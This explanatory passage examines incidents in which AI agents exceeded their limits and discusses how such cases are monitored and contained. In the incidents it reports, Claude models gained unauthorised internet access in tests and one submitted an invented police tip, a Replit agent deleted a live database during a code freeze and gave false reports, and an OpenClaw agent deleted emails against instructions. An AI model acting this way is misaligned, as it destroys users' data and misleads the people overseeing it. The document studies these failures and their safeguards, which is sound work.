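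In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its test runs. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company started with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It later added tests in which models were deliberately given access, and looked for the most serious incidents first.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. A fourth incident, which took place in January, was found in that set in August.

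Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An invented message in a public form would be much less serious, so the search could have included the tip's transcript without reporting it. A complete log therefore doesn't ensure timely detection, because someone also has to decide what to look for and look soon enough.

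Real-time checks avoid this delay when they detect the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that, by August, could block an action before the tool call ran, end the task and alert a person. It checked for models that aggressively probed or tried to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gained internet access. The police tip came from a test in which web access was part of the job, so the classifier might not have blocked the form even if it had been running in July.

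After finding the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and changed its training. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when tested. That check was necessary but easy to pass, because the engineers already knew the cases. A better test would use cases they hadn't seen.

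### A limit in text and a limit in software

A software limit, such as Claude Code's rule against pushing, still holds when the model doesn't follow its written instructions. The harness can enforce the limit, or a database can reject a change because the agent's account lacks permission.

The table gives a possible software limit for each incident. Each one also has a cost.

| Limit in text | Possible limit in software | Cost |
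|---|---|---|
| Change nothing during the freeze | The live database rejects all changes from the agent until the user lifts the freeze | The agent can't make an urgent repair |
| Suggest deletions and wait | The harness holds deletions until the user has approved a list | The user has to read the list carefully |
| Submit nothing destructive | The harness blocks every form submission | The agent can't use harmless forms, such as some search boxes |

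The first two limits are fairly easy to enforce in software, since a program can detect a change to a database or the deletion of an email. No simple program can detect every destructive action, so the developer has to block a wider class of actions, as in the table, or have a person or a second model, such as Claude Code's classifier, judge each one.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says the company thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating clearly which sites, actions and networks were allowed. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers.

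Software limits can fail too, and in several of Anthropic's cases a model got around them. A restriction on one tool is weak if the agent can get the same result with another. Permissions on the database are stronger than a filter on the agent's commands, because the database checks every request, whichever tool it comes from.

### Records and apologies

SFist (2025) described screenshots in which Replit's agent later called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". These statements aren't evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion, because a language model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible confession from the conversation without any record of what produced its earlier choice. In the experiment with the missing scientists, models asked about an omission mostly gave a reason other than the one the researchers had inserted.

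Lemkin could test the agent's statement about the rollback, and it was false. He also accused the agent of making up reports and user data to cover up its actions. False reports can show that the agent's output was unreliable, but it is harder to establish a motive for writing them. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent admitted its error "when pushed". This is another reason for caution, because a user who demands a confession may influence what the model writes.

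OpenClaw's agent also apologised and acknowledged that it had violated Yue's instructions, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. The apology doesn't rule out the compaction explanation. The agent evidently had some version of the instruction when it apologised, but Yue's angry messages could have put it back into the context. Only the exact text the model received before each deletion would show whether the instruction was there when the deletions began.

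The public evidence for both incidents is mostly the users' posts and screenshots. These support the account of the main events but aren't a complete log of tool calls and results.

The evidence for the police tip is stronger because Anthropic found the submission in its test logs and the police then found it in their tip records. Neither record shows why the model wrote it. Anthropic says Claude was apparently only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis may change its view of these cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

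### Why three incidents don't give a rate

To calculate how often agents go past a limit, researchers need to know how many times agents reached one and stopped. The accounts of these incidents don't include that number. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

The four incidents that the September search found in 481 million transcripts don't give a useful failure rate. Many of those runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach an outside system. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The count of four also leaves out any incidents the search failed to recognise.

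Publicity also skews which incidents are reported. Lemkin and Yue both described their losses on social media, and news outlets picked up the stories. Someone with a smaller audience might lose as much without any coverage, and an agent that waits for permission isn't news. The number of reported incidents could rise because more people use agents, even if each agent becomes more reliable.

A good record with one agent can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an agent has waited for permission in 20 separate sessions. If it had a 14% chance of failing in each session, independently of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row would still be

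(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 5%

So 20 clean sessions can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. And if compaction caused the failure, Yue's test inbox couldn't have revealed it however many sessions she ran, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She would have needed to fill the context with copies of old email and check whether the agent still waited.
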